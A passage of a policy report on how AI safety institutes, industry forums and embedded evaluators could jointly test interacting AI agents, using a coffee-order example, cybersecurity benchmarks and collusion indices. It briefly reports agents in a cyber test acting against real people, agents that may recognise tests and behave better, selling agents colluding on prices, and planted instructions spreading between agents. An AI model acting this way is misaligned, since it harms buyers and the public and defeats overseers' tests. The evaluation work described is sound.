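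The Farsi results give a more direct measure. Canada's institute looked for cases where people gave the agents similar marks across languages but the judge gave different ones. This happened in 5% of cases for Model C and 15% for Model D. Using the same judge is therefore not enough to make results comparable, and each institute also has to check a sample in its own language and report how many of the judge's errors were lenient and how many were strict.

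Human annotators are also an imperfect standard. They sometimes disagreed about the same record, for example over whether it was acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some preferred to mark difficult cases as impossible to assess, while others forced them into a pass or a fail.

Groups of agents would be harder to judge. If a judge were right about each agent 77% of the time and its errors were independent, it would be right about all four agents in a group only 0.77⁴, or 35%, of the time. The errors would probably overlap, which would raise that figure, but the judge would also have to follow messages from one log to another. Some group results don't need a judge. A program can check whether the buyer's and the supplier's records both show 18 bags on 7 March, and it can calculate the collusion index from profits.

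### The cybersecurity strand

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two open models, E and F. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The agents had to solve hacking puzzles by finding hidden text in a practice system. One benchmark, Intercode, has 79 puzzles, and the other, Cybench, has 40 that are much harder. At one setting, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F.

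The institutes first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, and then divided up the variations. They changed the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, the token limit, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on success. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at a task but barely changed between five and ten.

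Faults in the test environment noticeably affected the results. A keyword search found signs of trouble, such as a missing file or a service that did not respond, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle said to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A mistake like this would be even harder to spot in a test of two agents, because it would look like a misunderstanding between them.

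The report also contradicts itself about which model is sensitive to temperature. Its detailed results show Model E getting worse at high temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but its key findings swap the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap. The detailed results are more likely to be right, since they include the scores and a plausible explanation. A reader who had only the summary would adjust the wrong model. Other institutes therefore need the underlying data, even when a joint report looks finished.

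The two models also failed in different ways. Model E kept restating the same plan in 55% of its runs, compared with 4% for Model F. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, which Model E seldom did. A supplier's agent that keeps repeating its offer is a very different negotiating partner from one that walks away. An institute could use these differences, which success rates alone do not show, to choose counterparts for a group test.

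### Whether any of the agents interacted

In none of the three joint tests did AI agents interact with one another. In the third, each agent worked alone with its tools.

The planted instructions came closest, because another agent could write such a message. But their text is fixed, whereas a dishonest supplier's agent might rewrite a message that was ignored and try again. Many of them also did not work as attacks, because the agents copied them along with the rest of a web page and never treated them as orders.

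The organisers also removed the part of the original material most like a second agent. In some of the public benchmarks they borrowed from, a language model simulated the tools and made up each reply. Seah and colleagues replaced these with hand-written tools so that every agent in every language would get consistent replies. This made sense for their purpose, because differences between languages could otherwise have come from the tools. In a multi-agent evaluation, however, the tester wants to study the varied replies. The Network will have to keep results comparable in another way, such as by running more repetitions or using a common set of counterparts with fixed versions.

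### Principles and guidance in 2026

In the February statement, the members agree on eight points. They want evaluators to set clear objectives, make their methods transparent and repeatable, match the test conditions to the purpose, and check the quality of the results. Evaluators should also report each evaluation separately, make the headline findings understandable to non-specialists, support the validity of their results, and consider different languages and cultures. These points are sound advice for testing interacting agents, but none specifically concerns interaction. NIST's notice of the statement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, presents them as practices for automated evaluations.

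The statement also lists five open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the posts that members had published on three of them by July. The last column of the table is an inference.

| Open question | Post by July 2026 | What interacting agents add |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how the thing they measure could cause harm? | None | The theory has to explain how agents affect one another |
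| What should evaluators prioritise? | France: decide which decision the result will inform, and begin with light tests | Far more combinations to choose from |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada: be open about aims and methods, but withhold dangerous details | Several companies' secrets in one log |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None | A variable number of agents and roles |
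| How should evaluators test whole systems as well as models? | Singapore: use realistic environments, and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it | Parts of the system that belong to other companies |

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests on AI models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, get a model to perform at its real level, keep full logs, and find bugs. It also recommends checking automated judges against human marks on a representative sample, a step the third joint test had shown to be necessary.

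Besides agentic evaluations, the document omits tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and advice on building new evaluations. Both gaps matter for interacting agents, because a test for collusion has to measure what sellers' agents tend to do as well as what they can do, and evaluators have few such tests to reuse. UK AISI writes that members will next give particular attention to "agentic capabilities". If they take the phrase literally, the next document could cover agents but omit conflict and collusion.

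Some of the July advice would carry over with changes. For example, it warns evaluators not to adjust a test on the same items they use for the final result, and suggests setting aside about 20–30% of the items for that result. With groups, the tester would have to set aside whole kinds of agent, because setting aside only some combinations would leave the same agents in the others. Ten kinds of agent form 715 groups of four if a group can include the same kind more than once. If two kinds stay unused while the tester adjusts the test, the other eight form 330 of those groups. The remaining 385 contain at least one unfamiliar kind, and the tester can draw the final sample from them.

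The Network does not appear to have issued further joint guidance since July. Some members have continued in smaller groups, which need less agreement. After the third exercise, Singapore and South Korea ran their own test of data leakage. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

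### A possible joint test of interacting agents

The Network could begin with a test like the coffee order. Members would share one test environment, run the same protocol in several languages, and divide the combinations of agents among themselves. This would extend their third joint test, but no member appears to have proposed it.

The network's members already have software to build on. Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, send tasks to models, handle errors and log the results. Singapore ran its strand of the third test on Moonshot. In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI proposed code that translated each provider's format into Inspect's standard concepts, such as messages and tool calls. To test interacting agents, the members would also have to agree on how to log a message that one agent sends and another receives.

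Sharing an environment would save a lot of work. *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, in *The Straits Times*, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. The institute reported in December 2026 that AI models had solved it on its first use. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours. An environment for trade might last longer, because there is no final puzzle to solve and testers can keep measuring prices or failed orders as the agents improve. It would still need regular repairs and new scenarios.

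Members could run the environment on one institute's computers or each run a copy. A central version would be easier to keep identical, but a security failure there would affect everyone. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet access, monitoring runs in real time and reviewing its test design. Separate copies seem better for the coffee order, which needs no internet access. The institutes could run the same baseline first, as they did in the cybersecurity strand, to catch copies that no longer matched.

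If the buyer's and supplier's agents can each use any of the nine languages from the third test, there are 9 × 9, or 81, language arrangements. Institutes that each test only their own language would cover nine of these and miss the 72 in which the agents use different languages. With 156 tasks, testing all 81 would take 12,636 runs for a single pair of models. Members could instead test the nine same-language arrangements and pair English with each of the other eight languages in both directions, which makes 25 arrangements and 3,900 runs. This assumes that most cross-border trade between agents will involve English, which members would need to check.

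Multi-agent tests would also need different translation rules. For the third test, Singapore adapted the Hindi tasks to India by replacing M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money, and some mentions of IBAN, an international bank account format, with UPI, an Indian payment system. This made the tasks more realistic for an agent working alone. But when a Kenyan buyer's agent deals with an Indian supplier's agent, the difference between payment systems could cause a failure, and a translator who removed that difference would remove the failure from the test.

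Translators also sometimes changed a name in a task but forgot to change it in the matching tool, so some tools failed. In a group test, the organisers would first have to run each side against a counterpart with the same conventions. If the order still fails, the translation or one of the agents is probably at fault.

The last job is to divide up the groups. Ten members could each take about 72 of the 715 groups of four. At the earlier illustrative price of $7.40 a run, running each of its groups eight times would cost a member about $4,200 in computing, which even a small institute could probably afford. Running each group 300 times would cost about $159,000 per member.

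If only one institute tested each grouping, nobody could tell whether an unusual result came from the grouping or from the institute's set-up. Members could address this by all testing the same ten groupings. They would split the other 705 ten ways, so each institute would test about 81 in total, roughly 13% more than without the check. If one institute's results on the shared groupings were consistently higher than everyone else's, the others would know to examine its set-up before comparing any other results.

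UK AISI's statistical tool HiBayES could help with the analysis. In the third test, it separated the effects of the model, the benchmark and several settings, and included an interaction between model and temperature. The institutes could add terms for each pair of agents and each laboratory, but they would need enough repeated runs to estimate these terms. Even with ten attempts at each puzzle, the third test's results were highly uncertain once the institutes split them by setting.

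### Staff, powers and access

The third joint test shows how much work even single-agent tests take. Its report names about 70 contributors, and people had to review 2,808 records in Singapore's strand alone (156 tasks in nine languages with two models). In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes had time to try only two alternative sets of instructions, and some of their analysis covered just one benchmark. The full report came out about six months after the main findings, by which time many agents would have changed.

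Resources also differ between members. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Dividing the groupings equally would therefore strain the other members more. They could contribute in other ways, as Kenya did when it wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test. Such local knowledge is hard to replace, because an institute in London is unlikely to know how people in Nairobi commit fraud or write an order form.

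The Network should start testing groups of agents before single-agent testing is settled, since it may never be settled while the agents keep changing. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and the errors in the third test support her view. The Network could start with a small group test whose outcome a program can check, such as whether two order records match. This would avoid some of the hardest problems in the third test, including unreliable judges and disagreements about what counts as malicious. Tests for collusion or manipulation could follow once the members trust the environment.

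Even the Network's best-funded member depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to models, a problem that more staff would not solve. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports in September 2026 claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. UK AISI wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but added that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

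Each kind of agent appears in 220 of the 715 groupings, so if a company withdrew its agent, 31% of the planned groupings could not be tested. The work would also be divided unevenly if only one institute could use a model before its release, because that institute would have to run all 220 groupings that include it, about three times its equal share.

Countries outside the Network, such as China and India, pose a different problem because their companies' agents will also trade across borders. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the institutes' work to the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 researchers come from many regions. Finlay, who leads the responsible-AI organisation Partnership on AI, considers the Network one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits. A link with the panel could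 bring in other countries' views on what to measure, but it would not give the institutes access to more agents.

The institutes could start with open models, which they can test without anyone's permission. Most of the models in the third test had open weights, and every member could run the same version for as long as it liked, without a provider replacing it halfway through. An open model is also easier to share with a new partner. The institutes would learn little from the results about closed agents from the leading companies, so they would eventually need those companies to take part.

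## What industry forums can contribute, and access to companies' agents

The companies that own the leading closed agents already meet in industry forums. Some of these forums have legal arrangements that let rivals exchange sensitive information, but so far they have used these arrangements for purposes other than evaluating multi-agent risks. The four most relevant forums are the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons, the Agentic AI Foundation and the AI Verify Foundation. None of them appears to have published a test of interacting agents.

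### What the four forums have produced

The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about safety. According to the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information for nine safety or security purposes, including designing evaluations.

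Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets on biological and cyber risks. Rivals can therefore pool sensitive material and turn it into tests. But the agreement would cover only some failures between agents. It would cover a planted instruction that spreads from one company's agent to another's, because that would count as a weakness. The coffee order would probably fall outside all three subjects, because both agents worked as their owners intended. High prices set by sellers' agents would probably fall outside them too.

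In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious instructions can enter one agent's memory and spread to others, and that people can't realistically review every output when agents work in parallel. The forum also acknowledges that many security problems lack standard benchmarks, but it doesn't supply any.

One proposal in the brief is that an agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The coffee buyer's agent knows the company's budget, reads the supplier's messages and answers them, so it needs all three. The rule would be hard to apply to trade between agents for this reason. The forum had issued 23 briefs and technical reports by the end of July 2026, and no title in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* refers to testing agents together.

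MLCommons is further along with benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its main safety test, which gives a chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories and grades it on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. Each conversation is one prompt and one reply, so the test involves no interaction between agents.

In May 2025 MLCommons co-hosted a meeting of 34 organisations on the reliability of agents. It had asked its community to imagine deciding whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund (MLCommons, 2025). It has since developed the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, meant to help companies decide whether an agent is ready for use. Version 0.1 came out in December (MLCommons, 2025) and a release candidate in February (MLCommons, 2026). An agent partway up the ladder might, for example, have shown that it works in normal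 conditions but not yet that it can resist attackers. The ladder's levels appear to apply to one system at a time.

A newer MLCommons benchmark also has "agentic" in its name, but it measures how efficiently computing systems handle long agent tasks (Xu, 2026, *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark*).

The Agentic AI Foundation works on open-source software and protocols for connecting agents. Its *Safety, Messaging & Open Source Agents at AAIF Shanghai Meetup* describes a September 2026 gathering where Huawei presented work on how agents from different domains find one another, and Alibaba Cloud presented work on the messages they exchange. The talks covered the protocols MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. The account mentions trying out software in real systems, but not a joint test. The foundation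 could still be a good place to agree on a common message log, because its contributors write the software that carries the messages. It also reaches Chinese companies, whose government is not in the Network.

The AI Verify Foundation makes tools that check AI systems against internationally recognised principles. It helped develop AILuminate and leads an effort to add Chinese-language evaluation. Singapore used the foundation's Moonshot software to run its part of the Network's third joint test, so this forum perhaps has the closest working link to the institutes.

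### What only the companies hold

Testers can do a good deal without anyone's help. They can pay for access to models from several rivals, add their own instructions and tools, and let the resulting agents trade with one another. Many of the experiments described earlier worked in roughly this way. The tester then learns about the models, but not necessarily about the agents that companies actually use. Four things are missing:

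- Unreleased models: developers use new models internally before selling them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.
- The harness: this is the software around a model that manages its tools and memory. Two agents that run on the same model may behave differently because only one of them remembers how a particular supplier writes dates.
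- Interaction logs: these show which agents meet in practice and how often their dealings fail. The developer may hold some of them and the companies using the agents hold others.
- Incident data: companies know about their own failures and near misses. If someone at the café had spotted the wrong delivery date in time, outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

Outside evaluators' access to companies' agents has depended largely on the companies' goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) described evaluations as voluntary and subject to company discretion, with limited access for outsiders who had no existing relationship with a company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) find in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators still test a model through an external interface and do not see the systems in which its developer uses it.

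### What happens when one company refuses

Testing agents from four rival companies requires consent from all four. If each company has an 80% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, compared with 80% for a test of one company's agent.

Refusals also limit tests of mixed groups more than tests of single agents. Suppose ten companies each have one kind of agent and two refuse access. Testers can then test 20% fewer agents individually, but the number of possible groups of four different kinds falls by two-thirds, from 210 to 70.

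If a company withholds its agent, the test result can be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose four coffee sellers use agents to set prices. If the seller whose agent always undercuts the others refuses to take part, the remaining three agents may keep prices high in the test even though the real market is competitive. If the missing agent is instead the one whose high prices the others follow, the test may show competition where the real market has collusion. The tester could build a substitute from a public model, but would have to identify it as a guess in the report.

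Companies have reasons to wait for one another. A company that takes part risks bad publicity, while a rival that stays out can read the published findings for free. A forum could reduce this problem by having each company promise to join on condition that named competitors do too, so that none has to fear going first. Such promises wouldn't bring in a company that has decided never to join, but the forum could at least publish the names of those that declined.

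### Obstacles to a joint test and possible remedies

Much of the resistance could be easier to overcome if companies did not have to hand over their agents. A neutral host could instead connect the agents through sealed interfaces, which let messages through but hide how each agent works. For the coffee order, the test could run as follows:

1. The buyer's and the supplier's companies each register a fixed version of their agent and keep it on their own servers.
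2. The host gives each agent a temporary name, so that neither company knows whose agent is on the other side.
3. The host picks an order from a hidden collection and passes the messages between the agents.
4. The host compares the two final records to see whether both show 18 bags on 7 March.
5. Each company receives its own results, and the host publishes the combined failure rate.

This procedure is illustrative, and no forum appears to have proposed it. MLCommons has experience with part of it. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), its AILuminate benchmark used more than 24,000 prompts, and the tested models had no access to the prompts in advance or to the model that judged their answers. A joint test of agents would use up its scenarios faster, because each one reaches the companies' own servers.

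#### Trade secrets

A sealed interface hides the model and its instructions, but a competitor could still learn from an agent's behaviour. After a thousand negotiations, the buying company might work out the lowest price the supplier's agent will accept. The host could prevent most of this by using invented prices and limiting how many exchanges each company sees.

Secrecy also makes cheating easier. A company could connect a more careful agent than the one it sells, or its agent might recognise the test and behave better than usual. The host could buy ordinary access to the same product and compare how the two behave. Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased agent, so someone has to inspect the company's own systems.

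For inspections on company premises, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off-site, and using background checks and cooling-off periods. These measures suit an evaluator who works with one developer, but a cooling-off period that bars the evaluator from a competitor's offices also prevents them from comparing the two companies' agents. A joint test could use separate evaluators at each company and let only the neutral host see both sets of findings.

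#### Terms of use

A company's terms of use can forbid certain kinds of testing, and an evaluator who breaks them may lose access or face a lawsuit. An evaluator who tests agents from four companies together has to follow the restrictions of all four. If one company bans adversarial messages, the test can't include them, even if the others allow them.

The usual proposal is a legal safe harbour, which protects evaluators who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop supported the idea. Forum members could adopt one standard permission for joint tests without waiting for legislation. This permission would have to cover messages that one company's agent sends to another's, because only an agent's owner can authorise attacks on it.

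#### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other, especially about prices, costs and plans. The Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical arrangements that it says protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with competition law. The narrow scope of its agreement probably makes this easier. The same arrangements may not cover a joint test, because the forum designed them for sharing information about threats and weaknesses.

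A tester checking whether sellers' agents are colluding may want each seller's prices, costs and lowest acceptable offer. If the sellers saw one another's figures, the test could help them collude. A simulated market with invented costs avoids this for most purposes. If the tester needs real figures, the host could keep them and release only combined results, such as a collusion index for the whole market.

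Companies would also need to be careful about agreeing how to use the results. If rivals jointly decided to shut out any agent that failed, the excluded company might call it a boycott. It would be safer for the forum to report the result and let each company, marketplace operator or regulator decide how to respond.

#### Fear of blame

The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, so that companies do not trigger a legal duty by sharing information. In a joint test, a company may also worry about being blamed for someone else's mistake. Neither coffee agent broke its own company's rules, but journalists could easily name the better-known company in a headline.

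Pooling and anonymising results would help, but companies might still be identifiable. With two participants, each company knows who the other one is. Even with four, an agent may be recognisable by a distinctive habit, such as endlessly repeating the same offer. Anonymous results would also do little to help a café choose which agent to buy. As a compromise, the host could give companies a few months to fix the problem before publishing their names.

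Companies' rights to remove sensitive passages also need limits. If four companies independently redact 10% of the messages in a shared log, only about 66% (0.9⁴) remain, and the missing messages may be the ones that explain the failure. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. In a joint test, the host could apply one rule to the whole log and reject redactions that merely hide a mistake.

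### The embedded-evaluator commitments

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and have much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI.

Two earlier projects had shown that this was possible. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI followed in the summer, but its evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

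The September promises led to proposals about the details. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, more than 100 signatories asked for:

- evaluators who are independent of the companies and whose pay does not depend on what they find;
- several evaluation organisations with different expertise;
- openness about methods, findings and the access granted, with only limited non-disclosure agreements;
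- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. They would start with how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

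At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, NPR reported. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, announced that it had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that some developers have published principles for outside assessments. No evaluator appears to have published results from a permanent arrangement yet.

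More access does not necessarily mean better knowledge. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of the new access are useful. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers one approach, which is to establish what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Apollo Research similarly proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

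Suppose a developer claims that its agent can safely order coffee from other companies' agents. An embedded evaluator reads the agent's instructions, interviews the staff and watches 1,000 orders between copies of the agent. All the orders go through because both copies write dates the same way. The evaluator had excellent access, but the evidence does not support the claim. A hundred orders with a competitor's agent would have been more informative, even if the evaluator knew nothing about how either agent worked.

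### Access to one company and interactions between several

An evaluator embedded at a developer can still contribute a good deal to multi-agent evaluation. The developer may run many agents at once, and the evaluator can study how they interact without permission from anyone outside the company. The evaluator can also find out which outside agents the developer's agents encounter, replay messages that caused trouble, and check whether the version of an agent used in a joint test matches the one in use.

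The evaluator can't see why the other side acted as it did. When an outside supplier's agent reserves 18 crates, the buyer's records show the supplier's reply but not the instructions or stored date behind it. Also, if each evaluator tested only its host's agents, no group that mixes agents from different companies would be tested.

The open letter's conditions could leave another gap, because they allow companies to withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. This is a reasonable privacy protection, but the café and its supplier are customers of the companies that built their agents, so a developer could withhold the logs that would show what went wrong between them. The café and the supplier would have to consent separately to sharing those logs, perhaps when they join a marketplace or first use an agent to trade.

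Evaluators at different companies could cover much more if their contracts let them work together. The contracts would need to permit joint tests, require a common log format and allow both evaluators to give matching records to a neutral host. A forum could write one clause on this for all its members. Including it now, while developers are still negotiating their first permanent arrangements, would be easier than reopening each contract later. None of the proposals for embedded evaluators described here includes such a clause.

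### Who should set the tests

Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A forum reduces this problem somewhat, because rivals will object to a test that favours one of them. But all of them benefit from cheap tests that rarely delay a product, and none gains much from a test showing that agents help sellers overcharge. An industry-set test may therefore be fair to every participant and still leave out the failures that matter most to their customers.

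MLCommons is better protected against this than a forum made up only of developers. Its board includes academics and both small and large companies, and AILuminate's working group was open to anyone and chose which hazards to cover by consensus. But most participants were researchers and engineers, and the contributors included employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA. People who buy from sellers' agents would also need a say in a test for collusion.

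Companies' knowledge of their agents is a good reason to involve them in building a test and checking it for errors, but not to let them decide what counts as a pass. Outsiders can easily mistake a broken tool for a misbehaving agent, and a company's engineers can often tell which it is. The usual claim that only the companies have the necessary data is weaker for the coffee order, because the buyer and the supplier hold many of the logs. Where only the companies have the data, that is partly because they decide who else can see it.

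How much control a forum should have depends on who gains from the failure. For the coffee order, a forum could write the test, run it and publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) offers some precedent for agreement between rivals, describing an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. For collusion, the forum could arrange access and supply a common log format, while an institute or independent evaluator chose the scenarios, set the pass mark and published the findings.

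Certifying agents one by one is not enough, as the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned the US government. Forums will therefore also need to evaluate agents in combination. MLCommons could start by adding a task to its maturity ladder in which an agent has to place an order with a competitor's agent. It could build on its 2025 example of an agent that places orders and issues refunds, adding only a second agent to receive them.

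## How methods and results pass from one body to another

Suppose cafés each use a buying agent to purchase coffee on an online market, where four suppliers set their prices with selling agents from different developers. A regulator wants to know whether the selling agents collude. An industry forum could supply the agents, government institutes could run and repeat the test, and a standards body could settle the terms and the report format. The regulator would use the result, and incidents in the real market would show where the test needs revision. No multi-agent evaluation appears to have gone through all these steps, but some of the links between these bodies already exist.

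### From the forum to the institutes

The forum arranges access to a fixed version of each selling agent, with a description of its instructions, tools and memory. The suppliers also send the institutes logs of past sales, which are needed to build a realistic simulation. These logs should go directly to the institutes, not through the forum, because competitors could use one another's sales data to coordinate prices.

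A developer might hand over the model without the software around it. Singapore's institute observes in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that much evaluation research has focused on models, although people use AI through applications built on them. A selling agent tested without its record of rivals' prices may be unable to punish a rival that undercuts it, so it would look more competitive in the test than it is in the market.

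Removing personal data from the logs can also make them less useful for measuring collusion. Suppose a supplier replaces each café's name with a new random code every day. The institutes can't see when a café switches suppliers after a price rise, so they can't estimate how many customers a supplier loses by charging more. They need that figure to calculate the competitive price, and any error in it affects every collusion index they report. A code that stays the same throughout the log would hide the café's name but show the switch, though someone who knew the café's orders might still recognise it.

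Companies already have procedures for working with outside assessors. In a technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members use them to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement their own expertise. The assessments support two stages of a developer's risk process, one for dangerous capabilities and one for safeguards. Both stages concern the developer's own model, so the coffee test would need a further agreement covering how several developers' agents behave together.

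### From one institute to another

Institute A builds the simulation, runs it 30 times and sends its code and protocol to institute B, which also does 30 runs. Institute A finds an average collusion index of 0.60 (60% of the extra profit that perfect coordination would bring), while institute B finds 0.35. In both institutes the runs have a standard deviation of 0.20, which measures how much they vary. If the runs are independent, the standard error, or typical chance error, of the difference is:

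√(0.20²/30 + 0.20²/30) ≈ 0.05

The gap of 0.25 is nearly five standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so the two set-ups probably differ. With only five runs each, the standard error would have been about 0.13 and the same gap only about two standard errors, so the institutes might have attributed it to chance.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose each institute ran three batches of ten, and the runs within a batch had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a provider changed something between batches. Thirty runs would then be about as informative as five or six independent ones, and the gap would again be only about two standard errors. Institute B therefore needs the date and batch of every run as well as the average.

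The agents may even have behaved identically, because the index depends on the estimate of competitive profit. In the earlier example, where the sellers earn 16 and a monopoly would earn 20, estimating competitive profit at 10 gives an index of 0.60, while estimating it at 13.85 gives 0.35. The institutes should therefore exchange these profit figures as well as the index.

| Setting to check | How it could change the result |
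|---|---|
| Competitive and monopoly profits | The same earnings produce a different index |
| Agents' instructions | An emphasis on long-term profit can raise prices |
| Model version and provider | The provider may have replaced or compressed the model |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | An agent that reasons longer may foresee a price war and avoid it |
| Memory | An agent that remembers more rounds can punish undercutting |
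| What sellers can see | Immediate sight of rivals' prices makes a leader easier to follow |
| Buyers' behaviour | Buyers who compare more offers make high prices harder to sustain |
| Mix of sellers and starting prices | One agent may lead and the others may copy it |
| Length of the run and rounds counted | An average that includes early rounds may miss later collusion |
| Treatment of failed runs | Leaving out runs that ended in a price war raises the average |
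| Simulation code | A small correction can change who sells first |

The Network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, would help with some of these. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring method. It also warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, and that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero. The guidance is for tests of single models, so its list leaves out what each seller could see and how the buyers behaved.

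To find the cause, institute B could run institute A's complete package unchanged. If the index stays at 0.35, the institutes should look at the provider, the computers or something staff did by hand. If it rises to 0.60, the cause is in the files or settings, and the institutes could then swap half of the remaining suspect settings at a time. With 11 settings, this would isolate a single cause in at most four rounds, or 120 runs. This method could mislead them if two settings matter only in combination, such as a long memory and the ability to see rivals' prices.

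The institutes shouldn't simply average their results, because the average, 0.48, might describe neither market. If memory turns out to explain the difference, both results could be right, and the regulator would learn that sellers' agents with shorter memories collude less, which is more useful than either figure alone.

### From the institutes to a standards body

The institutes now send the standards body a list of terms and reporting fields, with the evidence for each. If memory explained the gap, one field would be the number of past rounds an agent can recall. A committee could easily weaken this to "relevant settings" to get agreement, and the next laboratory would leave memory out because it did not seem relevant. Publishing the comparison as a technical report alongside the standard would record why the field is there.

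*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sets out three models of cooperation through which institutes can take their work to standards bodies. It rates each model for responsiveness (how quickly it can keep up with AI), legitimacy and expertise.

| Model | Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
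| 1. Seoul signatories | Institutes of the countries that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul | High | Low | High | Testing, measurement and management |
| 2. United States and China | The two countries, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| 3. Globally inclusive | Members of SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Terms and connections between systems |

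The ratings are judgements, and SC 42's rating for expertise is debatable because companies send specialists to its working groups. According to the paper, national standards organisations often lack deep knowledge of AI themselves and may rely on industry for it. Institutes, which are public bodies, could give them technical advice instead, though many would first need a wider mandate and more staff.

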